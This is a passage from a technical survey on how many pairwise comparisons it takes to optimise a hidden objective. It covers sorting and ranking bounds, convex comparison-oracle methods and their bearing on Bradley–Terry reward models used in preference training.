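# Optimising a hidden objective from pairwise comparisons: query costs and what they imply for reward models

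## What a comparison reveals and what a reward model is

An optometrist fitting prescription lenses shows the patient two settings and asks "better or worse?". The patient can't put a number on how sharp either image is, but a series of these answers is enough to find a usable prescription. Hearing-aid fitting works the same way. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) gives both as examples of a general problem. An objective f assigns a value to every option, but nobody can observe these values, and a searcher can only choose two options and learn which is better. The question is how many comparisons the searcher needs to find a good option.

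Developers of language models face a version of this problem. They want responses that people find good, and it is easier for people to say which of two responses is better than to score either one.

A comparison query asks which of two options, x and y, is better, and its answer is one bit. A comparison oracle is whatever supplies the answer, such as a patient, a program or a language model. Optimisation researchers usually minimise the objective f, while language model researchers maximise a reward r. Setting r = −f converts between the two conventions.

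### Counting the questions

The query complexity of a problem is the number of comparison queries needed to reach a stated accuracy ε in the worst case over a class of objectives f. The searcher chooses a method first, and the worst case is the objective in the class on which that method performs worst. Jamieson and colleagues express this by taking the expected gap in value between the true optimum and the point a method returns after T queries, maximising it over all f in the class, and then minimising that maximum over all methods.

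To prove an upper bound, it is enough to give one method and show that it never needs more than a certain number of queries. A lower bound is a number of queries that no method can go below, so its proof has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has invented yet.

Suppose an optometrist is choosing among 64 lens strengths, and sight gets steadily worse on either side of the best one. Comparing two neighbouring strengths shows which side the best one is on, so the optometrist can find it in six queries by starting in the middle and halving the range each time. Five queries are not enough, because five one-bit answers form only 32 patterns and any of the 64 strengths could be the best. The upper and lower bounds are therefore both six.

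Halving is a case of adaptive querying, in which the searcher uses earlier answers to choose each pair. In passive querying, the searcher fixes or samples the pairs without regard to the answers. For the same row of lenses, this takes 63 queries instead of six, because the searcher has to compare every neighbouring pair. If one neighbouring pair is left out and it happens to contain the two best strengths, all the other answers are the same whichever of the two is better.

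### Why f, 2f and log(1 + f) look alike

Suppose for now that the oracle never errs. Let f take the values 0, 1 and 9 at three points. Then 2f takes the values 0, 2 and 18, and log(1 + f) takes the values 0, 0.69 and 2.30. All three functions put the points in the same order, even though the gaps between their values are very different.

The argument holds for any strictly increasing function g, such as doubling, or log(1 + t) for nonnegative t. By definition, f(x) < f(y) exactly when g(f(x)) < g(f(y)), so every query has the same answer under f as under g(f). A method that picks its next pair based on earlier answers therefore compares the same pairs and returns the same point in both cases.

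Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, also prove the converse, that two objectives that give the same answers everywhere must be strictly increasing transformations of each other. They illustrate this with three functions on the plane that no sequence of exact comparisons can tell apart. The first is the distance from the origin, which is convex. The second is the logarithm of one plus that distance, which is not convex. The third switches from the second function to the first at radius 1, so it has a jump there.

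Replacing f with g(f) doesn't change which option is best, since g(f) is smallest exactly where f is. But it can change the size of the gaps in value, which makes the phrase "to accuracy ε" ambiguous. A theorem that measures ε as a gap in value has to fix one particular f, usually by assuming something about its curvature. Scheinberg and Xiong avoid this choice by measuring the distance from the best option to the nearest point that is exactly as good as the one returned.

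### Three models of error

Patients and labellers make mistakes, and how many queries a searcher needs depends heavily on what kind. Write Δ for the absolute difference |f(y) − f(x)|. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, set out three standard models for the case Δ > 0:

- exact comparisons: P(correct) = 1
- bounded-error comparisons: P(correct) ≥ p, for one fixed p > 1/2
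- smooth comparisons: P(correct) = 1/2 + Φ(Δ)

In the last formula, Φ is a smooth function with Φ(0) = 0 and a positive slope at zero, so when two options are nearly equal, each answer has a probability close to 1/2. The link function, here 1/2 + Φ, turns a difference in value into the probability of each answer.

Bounded error is a minor problem if the oracle's errors are independent, because the searcher can repeat the question and take the majority answer. If each answer is correct with probability p = 0.75, eleven repetitions give the right majority about 97% of the time. The number of repetitions required grows in proportion to 1/(p − 1/2)², up to a logarithmic factor. Repetition doesn't correct persistent errors, where the oracle gives the same wrong answer each time the question is repeated.

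Under smooth comparisons, p is no longer fixed. It falls towards 1/2 as the options get closer in value, and a search for the best option ends up comparing such close options. But the error rate now provides information that exact answers don't, because how often x beats y depends on how much better x is.

The smooth model that matters most for language models is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a positive strength w and sets

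P(x beats y) = w(x) / (w(x) + w(y)).

With r = log w this becomes

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))),

a logistic curve in the difference of rewards.

| r(x) − r(y) | P(x beats y) | Odds | 1/(p − 1/2)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 1.1 to 1 | about 1,600 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 | about 19 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 55 to 1 | about 4 |

The last column shows that settling a difference of 0.1 takes roughly 85 times as many repeats as settling a difference of 1.

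The model implies that odds multiply. If x beats y at 2 to 1 and y beats z at 3 to 1, then x must beat z at 6 to 1. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows, following a 1955 argument by I. J. Good, that this requirement leads to the Bradley–Terry formula without any further assumption about the shape of the curve. Whether people's judgments meet this requirement is an empirical question.

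### Where the ideas came from

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that one observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions. The impression made by a handwriting specimen, for example, fluctuates, and Thurstone defined the scale of excellence as the spacing on which those fluctuations form a normal curve. He then used the proportion of "better" answers to place the specimens on that scale. Replacing the normal curve with a logistic one gives the Bradley–Terry model, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data almost equally well. Ernst Zermelo had worked out the logistic version for chess in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Researchers in numerical optimisation began using comparisons independently. Lewis, Torczon and Trosset (2000), in *Direct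 search methods*, recount how Enrico Fermi and Nicholas Metropolis fitted physical parameters on an early computer. They changed one parameter at a time, checked only whether the fit had improved, and halved the step when no change helped. Robert Hooke and T. A. Jeeves named this family of methods "direct search" in 1961. Its users could normally compute f but used only the ranking of its values. Jamieson and colleagues formalised the comparison oracle and derived bounds for it. Their condition, P(correct) ≥ 1/2 + min{δ₀, μΔ^(κ−1)} with positive constants δ₀ and μ, reduces to bounded error at κ = 1 and covers Thurstone's normal noise at κ = 2.

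### From preference labels to a reward model

In reward modelling, the options are texts. The standard procedure, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), starts with a language model pretrained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned on examples of good responses. Labellers see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and each recorded choice is a preference label. In one example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models, the question was who is president of South Africa. Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The labeller preferred GPT-4's answer.

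A reward model is a function r(q, a) that takes a prompt q and a response a and returns a score. Developers often build one by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model with a layer that returns a single number. In the simplest version, which most theorems assume, developers train only this new layer. The score is then a weighted sum of d features that the rest of the network computes from the prompt and response. For the smallest GPT-2 model, d is 768, and for GPT-3 it is 12,288.

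Training looks for the scores under which the recorded labels are most probable according to the Bradley–Terry model. With a⁺ for the response that the labeller chose, a⁻ for the one rejected and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), it maximises the average over all labels of

log σ(r(q, a⁺) − r(q, a⁻)).

A label adds a penalty of 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. If developers train only the last layer, fitting the model is ordinary logistic regression on differences between feature vectors, but they usually train the whole network. Either way, the penalty depends only on score differences, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the fit. As Liu and colleagues put it, only reward differences are identifiable, so even unlimited labels would determine nothing more.

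The reward model then stands in for the labellers. The language model, seen as a probability distribution π over responses (a "policy"), writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts π so as to maximise

average of r(q, a) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is usually the fine-tuned model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β > 0 sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards responses that exploit mistakes in the reward model. Labellers take no part in this stage, so it adds no information about their preferences beyond the T labels already collected. One-stage methods such as direct preference optimisation fit the policy to the labels without a separate reward model, but they use the same kind of data.

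### Three different goals

The optometrist needs to find one good lens and doesn't need to rank the bad ones. A reward model's task is harder, and much confusion about how many comparisons "preference learning" takes comes from treating different tasks as the same.

Suppose three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, have true rewards of 4, 1 and 0. Finding the best option means identifying A. Ordering every pair correctly also requires knowing that B beats C. Estimating the reward differences requires knowing that A beats B by 3 points and B beats C by 1. A model that scores the responses 4, 0 and 1 finds the best option but puts B and C in the wrong order. If it scores them 2, 1 and 0 instead, it orders every pair correctly but puts A only 1 point ahead of B instead of 3.

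Each goal requires more information than the one before it. To find the best option, a searcher can drop B and C once A has beaten both, without comparing them with each other. A full ranking also requires the order of B and C, found directly or by inference. Exact comparisons cannot reveal the differences between scores, however many queries are made, because the scores 4, 1, 0 and 2, 1, 0 give identical answers. If the link function is known, smooth comparisons can reveal these differences, because A would beat B 95% of the time under the first set of scores and 73% under the second.

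Policy training depends on the size of the differences between rewards. The policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β). If π₀ treats the three responses as equally likely and β = 1, the true rewards lead to a policy that answers A about 94% of the time. The scores 2, 1 and 0 also put every pair in the right order, but they lead to a policy that answers A about 67% of the time and B about 24%.

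## Counting arguments for error-free comparisons

The six-query bound for the 64 lenses came from counting, and the same argument works for any task with exact comparisons. A method that asks T questions gets back one of at most 2^T sequences of answers. Two objectives that produce the same sequence look identical to it, so it returns the same output for both. If a task has M possible outcomes and each needs its own output, then 2^T must be at least M, which gives

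T ≥ log₂ M.

We can draw the method as a tree in which each fork is a query and each leaf is an output. An adaptive method can put a different query on each branch, but each fork still has only two branches, so a tree of depth T has at most 2^T leaves.

The bound also holds for randomised methods. Such a method in effect draws one of these trees at random and follows it. In any binary tree with M leaves, the average depth of a leaf is at least log₂ M. If all M outcomes are equally likely, every tree therefore needs at least log₂ M queries on average, and so does the randomised method. There must then be at least one outcome for which the method needs at least that many queries in expectation. This step from averages to worst cases is Yao's minimax principle, which Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, describes as the most powerful tool then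 available for proving lower bounds on randomised methods.

When some outcomes are more likely than others, the average number of comparisons can be lower. *Self-Improving Algorithms* (2009) gives the general rule that the expected number of comparisons is at least the entropy of the output. Entropy is the average of log₂(1/probability) over the outcomes, and it equals log₂ M when all outcomes are equally likely.

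### A point in a cube

Suppose the task is to locate the best point in a d-dimensional unit cube to within ε in every coordinate. There are infinitely many points, but volume can take the place of counting. An output is correct only for points inside a box of side 2ε around it, and that box has volume (2ε)^d. The boxes have to cover the whole cube, so the method needs at least (1/(2ε))^d different outputs, and

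T ≥ d · log₂(1/(2ε)).

For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 100 × log₂ 50, or about 564 comparisons. Halving ε adds one comparison per coordinate, or 100 in total here.

The bound is nearly tight for some objectives. Let f be the squared distance to an unknown point. Comparing two options that differ only in one coordinate, with values 0.4 and 0.6, shows whether the unknown point lies above or below 0.5 in that coordinate. Six comparisons of this kind, each halving the interval, narrow the coordinate to an interval of length 1/64. Its midpoint is within 0.008 of the right value, so 600 queries are enough for all 100 coordinates. Other convex objectives are harder because the best value of one coordinate can depend on the others.

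### Sixteen responses to one prompt

Suppose a searcher wants to find the best of 16 responses to one prompt, with no ties and no other information about them. Any of the 16 could be the best, so counting gives a lower bound of log₂ 16 = 4 queries, but the searcher needs 15. A response that has never lost a comparison could still be the best, so the searcher can't be sure of the winner until the other 15 have each lost at least once, and each query produces only one loser. Fifteen queries are also enough, because the searcher can compare the first two responses, then compare the better one so far with each remaining response in turn.

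The counting bound is so loose here because it treats every answer as a full bit of information. An answer could rule out half the range in the lens example, but it rules out only one candidate when the responses are unrelated.

For sorting, the counting bound is close to the number of queries needed. Sixteen responses have 16! ≈ 2.1 × 10¹³ possible orders, and log₂(16!) is about 44.3, so any method needs at least 45 queries in the worst case. Building a sorted list one response at a time takes at most 49. The method compares each new response with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. The second response takes one query, the next two take up to two each, the next four up to three each, and the last eight up to four each.

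A good initial guess can bring the average number of queries below 45. Suppose the searcher's guessed order is right with probability one half, and all the other orders are equally likely. The entropy is then about 23 bits. The searcher can check the 15 neighbouring pairs of the guessed order and sort from scratch if any of them is wrong, which takes at most 39.5 queries on average.

Passive querying is much more expensive. Suppose someone draws pairs at random from the 120 possible ones, with repeats allowed. The seventh-best and eighth-best responses have nothing between them, so no chain of other comparisons can reveal which is better. The same is true of every pair of neighbours in the true order, so all 15 of these pairs must turn up, and once they have, the order is known. While j of them are still missing, the next one takes 120/j draws on average. The expected total is

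120 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/15) ≈ 398.

Drawing without repeats lowers the average to about 113, which is still nearly all of the 120 pairs.

Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) apply this reasoning to language models in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*. They calculate that, for K responses to a prompt, random pairing takes on the order of K² log K comparisons. Their proof requires every pair to be drawn, which would take about 644 draws for 16 responses. Requiring only neighbouring pairs gives the same order of growth. Observing an exact score for each response takes K scores, so they conclude that scoring reduces the number of observations by a factor of order K log K.

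Most of that saving comes from using random pairs as the baseline. Adaptive sorting takes only order K log K comparisons, so the saving over sorting is only of order log K. For 16 responses, 16 scores would replace at most 49 comparisons. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that sorting takes fewer comparisons, but say developers usually collect labels in batches. In sorting, the choice of each new pair depends on the previous answers, and the method relies on those answers being correct.

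### Ranking in a few dimensions

Sorting takes many comparisons because all 16! orders are possible. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, study a case in which most orders are impossible. They place n objects at known positions in d-dimensional space and assume that a person ranks them by distance from an ideal point that the searcher doesn't know. If the objects are responses, two dimensions might be length and formality, and each person's ideal point would be the combination they like best.

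The answer to a query about two objects is then the one closer to the ideal point. The points equally far from both objects form a boundary, a line in the plane or a hyperplane in higher dimensions, and the answer shows which side of it the ideal point is on. The boundaries for all pairs divide the space into regions, and people whose ideal points lie in the same region have the same ranking. The number of possible rankings therefore equals the number of regions.

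If the 16 responses lie along a line, the boundaries are the 120 midpoints between pairs, and these cut the line into 121 intervals. The searcher can find the right interval in seven queries by halving. For higher dimensions, the number of regions Q(n, d) follows from

Q(n, d) = Q(n − 1, d) + (n − 1) · Q(n − 1, d − 1),

starting from Q(1, d) = Q(n, 0) = 1. For 16 responses this gives:

| Dimensions | Possible rankings | Lower bound on queries |
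|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 7 |
| 2 | 6,701 | 13 |
| 3 | 225,101 | 18 |
| 15 or more | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 45 |

When n is much larger than d, the number of rankings grows like n^(2d), so the lower bound is of order d log n instead of n log n. There is no saving when n is at most d + 1 (last row), because every order is then possible. The same limit applies to scores that are weighted sums of d features, so a reward model with the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2 can generally put 16 responses in any order.

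In two or more dimensions, some rankings take far more queries to identify than the counting bound. To be sure of a ranking, the searcher has to ask about every boundary of its region. If one is missing, the ranking on the other side of that boundary also fits all the answers. Jamieson and Nowak place n points along a parabola in the plane and show that one of the regions has n − 1 sides. If someone's ideal point lies in that region, the searcher needs at least n − 1 queries to identify their ranking. For 1,000 points, that is 999 queries, while the counting bound is only 37.

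Regions like this are rare. For any number of straight lines in a plane, the regions between them have fewer than four sides on average. Jamieson and Nowak therefore assume that all possible rankings are equally likely and analyse the average number of queries. Their method needs at most a constant times d log n queries on average, which removes the gap.

The method takes the objects in random order and adds them to the ranking one at a time. It queries a pair only when earlier answers don't settle the comparison, which means the boundary for that pair crosses the region where the ideal point could still be. After k objects that region is usually small, and the chance that a new boundary crosses it is of order d/k². The next object has k possible comparisons with earlier ones, so the average number of queries it needs is of order d/k. Summing over all n objects gives a total of order d log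 n queries.

The rankings don't have to be equally likely. If none has more than c times its equal share of the probability, the average number of comparisons grows by at most a factor of c. Jamieson and Nowak also simulated 100 objects in 1 to 100 dimensions, and the method never used more than twice as many comparisons as the lower bound. They drew the ideal points uniformly from a cube, which doesn't make all rankings equally likely, so the simulations are some evidence that the method works outside the theorem's conditions.

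Knowing the positions helps passive querying very little. Every region has at least d boundaries, and to determine the ranking, a random selection must include all the pairs that produce them. For 16 responses in the plane, an even chance of success requires at least 85 of the 120 pairs.

### What hidden values cost

A query that returns a value can carry more than one bit. If there are k possible values, the counting bound falls from log₂ M to about log₂ M / log₂ k. Doerr and Winzen (2011), in *Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity*, measured what a searcher loses when it sees the ranking of its guesses but not their values.

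In the main example, BinaryValue, the searcher has to find a secret string of n bits. The positions have weights 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(n−1), in an order the searcher doesn't know. A guess's score is the total weight of the positions where it matches the secret string.

If the searcher sees the scores, ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 2 guesses are enough. Suppose n = 4, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the first guess scores 10. The only way to make 10 is 8 + 2, so the guess is right at the positions with weights 8 and 2 and wrong at the other two, but the searcher doesn't yet know which positions have which weights. The second guess flips the bits in half of the positions. If weight 8 no longer matches, its position is in the flipped half; otherwise, it is in the other half. The searcher can work out the half for every other weight from the same score. The third guess flips one bit in each half, which gives the exact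 position of every weight. The searcher then knows which bits of the first guess were wrong, and the fourth guess is the secret string. For 1,024 bits, the same procedure takes 12 guesses.

Now suppose the searcher sees only the ranking of all its guesses so far. Each weight is greater than all the smaller weights combined, so when two guesses differ at several positions, the heaviest of those positions determines which guess ranks higher. Comparing two guesses therefore reveals the secret bit at that position and nothing about the bits at lighter positions. A labeller who considers style only when two responses are equally accurate would give answers of this kind.

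A ranking of m guesses contains m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, but these reveal at most m − 1 bits. Splitting the guesses into two groups at the heaviest position where they differ, then splitting each group in the same way until every guess is alone, takes exactly m − 1 splits. Any two guesses are separated at one of these splits, and comparing them reveals the bit at that split's position. After m guesses, at least 2^(n−m+1) strings are still equally likely, and Doerr and Winzen conclude that the searcher needs more than n − 1 guesses in expectation. For 1,024 bits, this means more than 1,023 guesses instead of 12. Their bound holds even if the searcher knows the weight of each position, in which case a single score would reveal the whole string.

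Simple counting would miss most of this loss because it allows all m! rankings of m guesses, while at most 2^(m−1) of them can occur in this puzzle for any given set of m guesses. *Information Utilization Ratio in Heuristic Optimization Algorithms* (2016) gives an upper bound of log₂(m!) bits for a full ranking of m guesses. By that measure, 171 guesses could be enough for 1,024 bits.

Hiding the values doesn't always add so many guesses. In a second puzzle, OneMax, every position has weight 1, so the score is the number of matching bits. Order n/log n guesses are enough whether the searcher sees scores or only rankings. With that many random guesses, every score close to n/2 is likely to appear. Guesses with equal scores share a rank, so the searcher can work out the scores near n/2 from the ranked groups.

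A guess in these puzzles also gives more information than a comparison query, since it returns its place among all earlier guesses. With m earlier guesses, finding that place takes about log₂ m comparison queries. With comparison queries alone, both puzzles take order n queries, because there are n bits to learn and the searcher can learn them by flipping one bit at a time and checking whether the result is better.

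### Choosing among 2ⁿ combinations

BinaryValue and OneMax both add up a contribution from each position. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper bound for all such sums. Given n items with unknown weights and a family F of allowed combinations, the goal is to find the lightest combination in F. Each query compares the total weights of two combinations in F. For example, the items could be stretches of road and the combinations routes between two towns. Writing each combination as a vector of n zeros and ones makes the objective linear.

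The family can contain up to 2ⁿ combinations. If they were as unrelated as the 16 responses, finding the best would take |F| − 1 queries, which could be about 10³⁰ for 100 items. Cohen-Addad and colleagues show that order n log² n · log|F| queries are enough for any family. Since log₂|F| is at most n, this is at most about n², ignoring logarithmic factors. The counting bound is log₂|F|, so a gap of roughly a factor of n remains.

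The saving is possible because the answers to some comparisons imply the answers to others. Suppose the searcher learns that {c} is no heavier than {a}, and that {a} is no heavier than {a, b}. The second answer means that b's weight isn't negative, so {b, c} can't be lighter than {c}, and the searcher can discard {b, c} without a query.

The method repeats three steps:

1. Draw a random sample of order n log n combinations from those still in contention.
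2. Sort the sample using comparison queries.
3. Discard every combination that the sorted sample proves to be no lighter than the lightest one in it.

The third step needs no queries. Let y₁, y₂, …, yₘ be the sorted sample, lightest first. The method discards x if x − y₁ is a sum of nonnegative multiples of the differences y₂ − y₁, y₃ − y₂ and so on, because none of these differences has negative weight, so x cannot be lighter than y₁. In any collection of 0/1 vectors, this kind of inference from the rest fails for at most order n log n vectors. A sample twice that size eliminates at least half of the remaining combinations on average. After about log₂|F| rounds, therefore, few enough remain to sort directly, and each round uses order n log² n queries.

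For 16 responses, this method has no advantage over the simple one, which takes 15 queries. It helps when the options far outnumber the features that determine their value. If the weights are whole numbers between −B and B, and B is much smaller than n, a different method does better, sorting the entire family using on the order of nB log(nB) queries.

A method can use few queries and still need a long computing time. Step 3 has to check every remaining combination, and there can be close to 2ⁿ of them. Doerr gives another example, the maximum clique problem, which asks for the largest group of people in a network who all know each other. With value queries, a searcher can ask about each pair, so 4,950 queries reveal everything about a network of 100 people. The searcher still has to find the largest group, and a method that did this in polynomial time for every network would prove that P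 = NP. The theorem of Cohen-Addad and colleagues also covers problems of this difficulty, so their general method can take exponential time.

Fast methods also exist for some families. One task is to find the cheapest set of cables that connects a group of towns without loops. Knowing the order of the cable prices is enough, because the searcher can go from the cheapest cable to the most expensive and keep each one that joins two unconnected parts of the network. The oracle compares only whole networks, but if two cables lie on a common loop, there are two valid networks that differ only in those cables, so one query shows which cable is cheaper. Cables that don't share a loop never need comparing. With n possible cables, this takes on the order of n log n queries and about n² computing steps.

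## Convex optimisation with error-free comparisons

Halving the search range one coordinate at a time works only if the best value of each coordinate doesn't depend on the others. In most problems it does, just as the best bass setting on a sound system depends on the volume. Most theorems for such problems assume that the objective is convex and smooth.

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. A bowl is convex and an egg box is not. The gradient ∇f(x) lists the slopes of f at x along each of the d coordinates. As a vector, it points in the direction in which f rises fastest, and its length is the slope in that direction. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane at any point x:

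f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩.

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. A point where the gradient is zero is therefore a global minimum.

A function is L-smooth if moving a distance t changes its gradient by at most Lt, which limits how sharply the graph can bend. Suppose the search starts at x₀, at most a distance R from the minimum x*. Smoothness then means that f(x₀) is at most LR²/2 above the lowest value. How hard it is to get within ε of that value depends on the ratio

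A = LR²/ε.

If A = 10,000, the searcher may have to shrink the initial gap by a factor of 5,000.

### Finding the direction of the gradient

The searcher can learn whether f rises or falls along a unit vector v by comparing x with x + hv, where h is a small distance. Because f is smooth, the change in f differs from h⟨∇f(x), v⟩ by at most Lh²/2. If f rises, the slope along v is at least −Lh/2, so a smaller h gives a sharper test.

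In 2024, Chenyi Zhang and Tongyang Li proposed a way to combine such tests. Suppose d = 3 and the gradient, unknown to the searcher, is (−1, 5, 2).

1. Find the sign of each slope. The searcher moves slightly along each coordinate in turn and finds that f falls, rises and rises. This takes d comparisons.
2. Find the steepest coordinate. To compare coordinates 2 and 3, the searcher moves uphill along coordinate 2 and equally far downhill along coordinate 3. The slope of this combined move is 5 − 2 = 3, so f rises and coordinate 2 is steeper. Finding the steepest of all d coordinates takes d − 1 comparisons.
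3. Find the ratio of every other slope to the steepest one. For coordinate 3, the searcher moves one unit along it and −b units along coordinate 2. The slope is 2 − 5b, so f rises if b is below 0.4 and falls if b is above it. Trying b = 0, then 0.5, then 0.25 halves the range each time, and ten comparisons narrow it from [−1, 1] to a width of 0.002.
4. Scale the result to length 1. The ratios (−0.2, 1, 0.4) become (−0.18, 0.91, 0.37).

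Let ε be the allowed distance between the estimated unit vector and the true one. The errors in the ratios add up, so each ratio must be accurate to about ε/√d, and the routine needs on the order of d log(d/ε) comparisons in total. Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, give an exact count for their version of this routine, which takes 16,984 comparisons when d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01.

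If f were ten times as large, the gradient would be (−10, 50, 20), but the answer to every comparison would stay the same. Exact comparisons can therefore reveal the gradient's direction but not its length. Chen and colleagues point out that under smooth comparisons, the answer probabilities also have a gradient, which is proportional to ∇f(x).

Scheinberg and Xiong need the same order of comparisons, but their method looks for directions in which f neither rises nor falls. In a plane spanned by two directions, the searcher finds one direction in which f rises and one in which it falls, then repeatedly tests the direction halfway between them. Doing this in d − 1 suitably chosen planes gives d − 1 flat directions at right angles to each other. Only one line is perpendicular to all of them, and a final comparison shows which way f rises along it. The distance h can be about d times as large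 as in Zhang and Li's routine, which helps in practice because very close points are hard to compare reliably.

Both routines need h to be small enough, and how small depends on L and the length of the gradient, which the searcher may not know. For convex problems, Scheinberg and Xiong also give a version that sets h automatically. It compares x with the points at distance h on either side. If both are worse, h is too large to show which way is downhill, so the searcher halves it. Once one of the points is at least as good as x, convexity guarantees that f doesn't rise in that direction at x. Testing both sides roughly doubles the number of comparisons.

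No method can do much better. Suppose f is linear, so its gradient is the same unit vector everywhere. A comparison then shows only which side of a plane through the origin this vector lies on. At best, each answer halves the part of the sphere where it could be, and locating it to within ε means shrinking that part to a share of order ε^(d−1). From this, Scheinberg and Xiong derive a lower bound of

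(d − 1) · log₂(1/(πε)) − 1

comparisons. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is just under 5,000, so the routine above uses about 3.4 times the minimum.

A randomised first step removes the extra log d from the upper bound. In *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) draw d random perpendicular directions, reverse those that point downhill, and add them all up. With probability at least 2/3, the sum is close enough to the gradient's direction to replace the steepest coordinate in step 3. The other slopes then can't all be large compared with the slope along the sum, so most of the searches can start from a short interval. This reduces the number of comparisons to order d log(1/ε), which they prove is optimal. In their experiments with a standard test function in 100 dimensions, the method took an average of 926 comparisons for ε = 0.2 and 1,321 for ε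 = 0.01. The largest error for ε = 0.01 was about 0.0005, so the settings were stricter than necessary.

Checking a guessed direction can take fewer comparisons than finding one. Tao and colleagues test random directions tilted slightly away from the guess. On average, f falls along at least 80% of them if the guess is within ε of the true direction, and along at most 77.5% if it is more than 2ε away. Telling these two cases apart with probability 2/3 takes 3,516 comparisons, whatever the dimension.

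### Normalised descent

A searcher who knows the direction of the gradient but not its length can use normalised descent, which takes downhill steps of a fixed length. To see how many steps it needs, let n be the unit vector along the gradient at x, and let s = ⟨n, x − x*⟩, the distance from x* to the plane through x perpendicular to n.

A step of length δ changes the squared distance to x* by −2δs + δ². As long as s is at least δ, the squared distance falls by at least δ² per step. It starts at no more than R², so this can go on for at most R²/δ² steps.

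Once s is below δ, some point on the perpendicular plane is within δ of x*, and by smoothness its value is at most Lδ²/2 above the minimum. The same bound holds at x, because the tangent-plane inequality shows that no point on the plane has a lower value than x. Choosing δ so that Lδ²/2 = ε gives at most A/2 steps, or 5,000 for A = 10,000. The searcher keeps the best point so far, which takes one extra comparison per step. Each direction takes about d comparisons, so the total is of order dA, ignoring logarithms.

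### Cutting planes

The tangent-plane inequality also shows that every point on the uphill side of the perpendicular plane is at least as bad as x. A cutting-plane method uses this to shrink a region known to contain x*. It finds the gradient direction at the region's centre and discards the uphill part. A cut through the centre of gravity removes at least 37% of the volume.

All points within √(2ε/L) of x* are good enough. Once the region has less volume than this ball, one of the cuts must have discarded a good enough point, and the centre where the searcher made that cut is at least as good. The initial volume is of order (√A)^d times the ball's volume, up to a constant raised to the power d, so the number of cuts is of order d log A. Each cut needs a new direction, so the total is of order d² comparisons, again ignoring logarithms.

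Early versions needed more comparisons. *Smooth Convex Optimization Using Sub-Zeroth-Order Oracles* (Karabag, Neary and Topcu, 2021) gave the first comparison method with a known convergence rate polynomial in d, at about d⁴ comparisons. It uses the ellipsoid method, which replaces the remaining region with a slightly larger ellipsoid after each cut. This makes the centre easy to find but requires more cuts.

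Cutting planes work well when the searcher needs high accuracy, since the number of comparisons depends on A only through logarithms. The disadvantage is that this number grows with d. As Scheinberg and Xiong note, the searcher also has to store a description of the whole region, which takes memory of order d² or more.

### How to accelerate without gradient lengths

With exact function values, a searcher can use fewer queries than either method when A is between 1 and d². Each gradient, including its length, can be estimated from order d values at neighbouring points. Yurii Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, from 1983, then needs about √A gradients, for a total of order d√A values.

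This method seemed unusable with comparisons because its step sizes depend on the length of the gradient. Another standard approach is to add a small multiple of ‖x − x₀‖² to f. The sum is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Aleksandr Lobanov and colleagues had published an accelerated comparison method for such functions in 2024. But comparisons of f don't determine comparisons of the sum. Suppose f is 0 at u and 1 at v, and the added term is 2 at u and 0 at v. The sum is then lower at v. Tripling f would leave its comparisons unchanged but make the sum lower at u.

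Zhang and Li left it as an open question whether comparison methods could be accelerated without strong convexity. Richtárik and Mahran answered it in November 2026 with a variant of a method that Arkadi Nemirovski published in 1982. It keeps a running total m of all the unit gradient vectors so far. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Find the unit gradient vector n at the current point x and add it to m.
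2. Find the lowest point p on the line that runs downhill from x in the direction −n.
3. Find the lowest point on the plane through x₀ that contains p and the direction m. This becomes the new x.

The second step searches for the right distance to move, so it doesn't require the length of the gradient. Comparisons are enough for both the search on the line, which can use bisection, and the search on the plane, which can use a cutting-plane method. The search on the plane takes few comparisons because there are only two dimensions.

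The proof starts with the case where each step is exact. G is the length of the gradient at x, Δ is the gap between f(x) and the minimum, and K is the number of iterations.

An ordinary gradient step moves a distance G/L and lowers f by at least G²/(2L). The searcher doesn't know G, but that step ends somewhere on the line, so the lowest point on the line is at least as low. The plane search does no worse than that point, so every iteration lowers f by at least G²/(2L).

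At the point in a plane where f is lowest, f has no slope within the plane. The next gradient is therefore perpendicular to both m and x − x₀. Each unit vector is added to m at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem m has length √K after K iterations. Its length would be K if the vectors all pointed the same way.

By convexity, Δ ≤ ⟨∇f(x), x − x*⟩. The gradient is perpendicular to x − x₀, so x₀ can replace x on the right-hand side. Dividing by G gives

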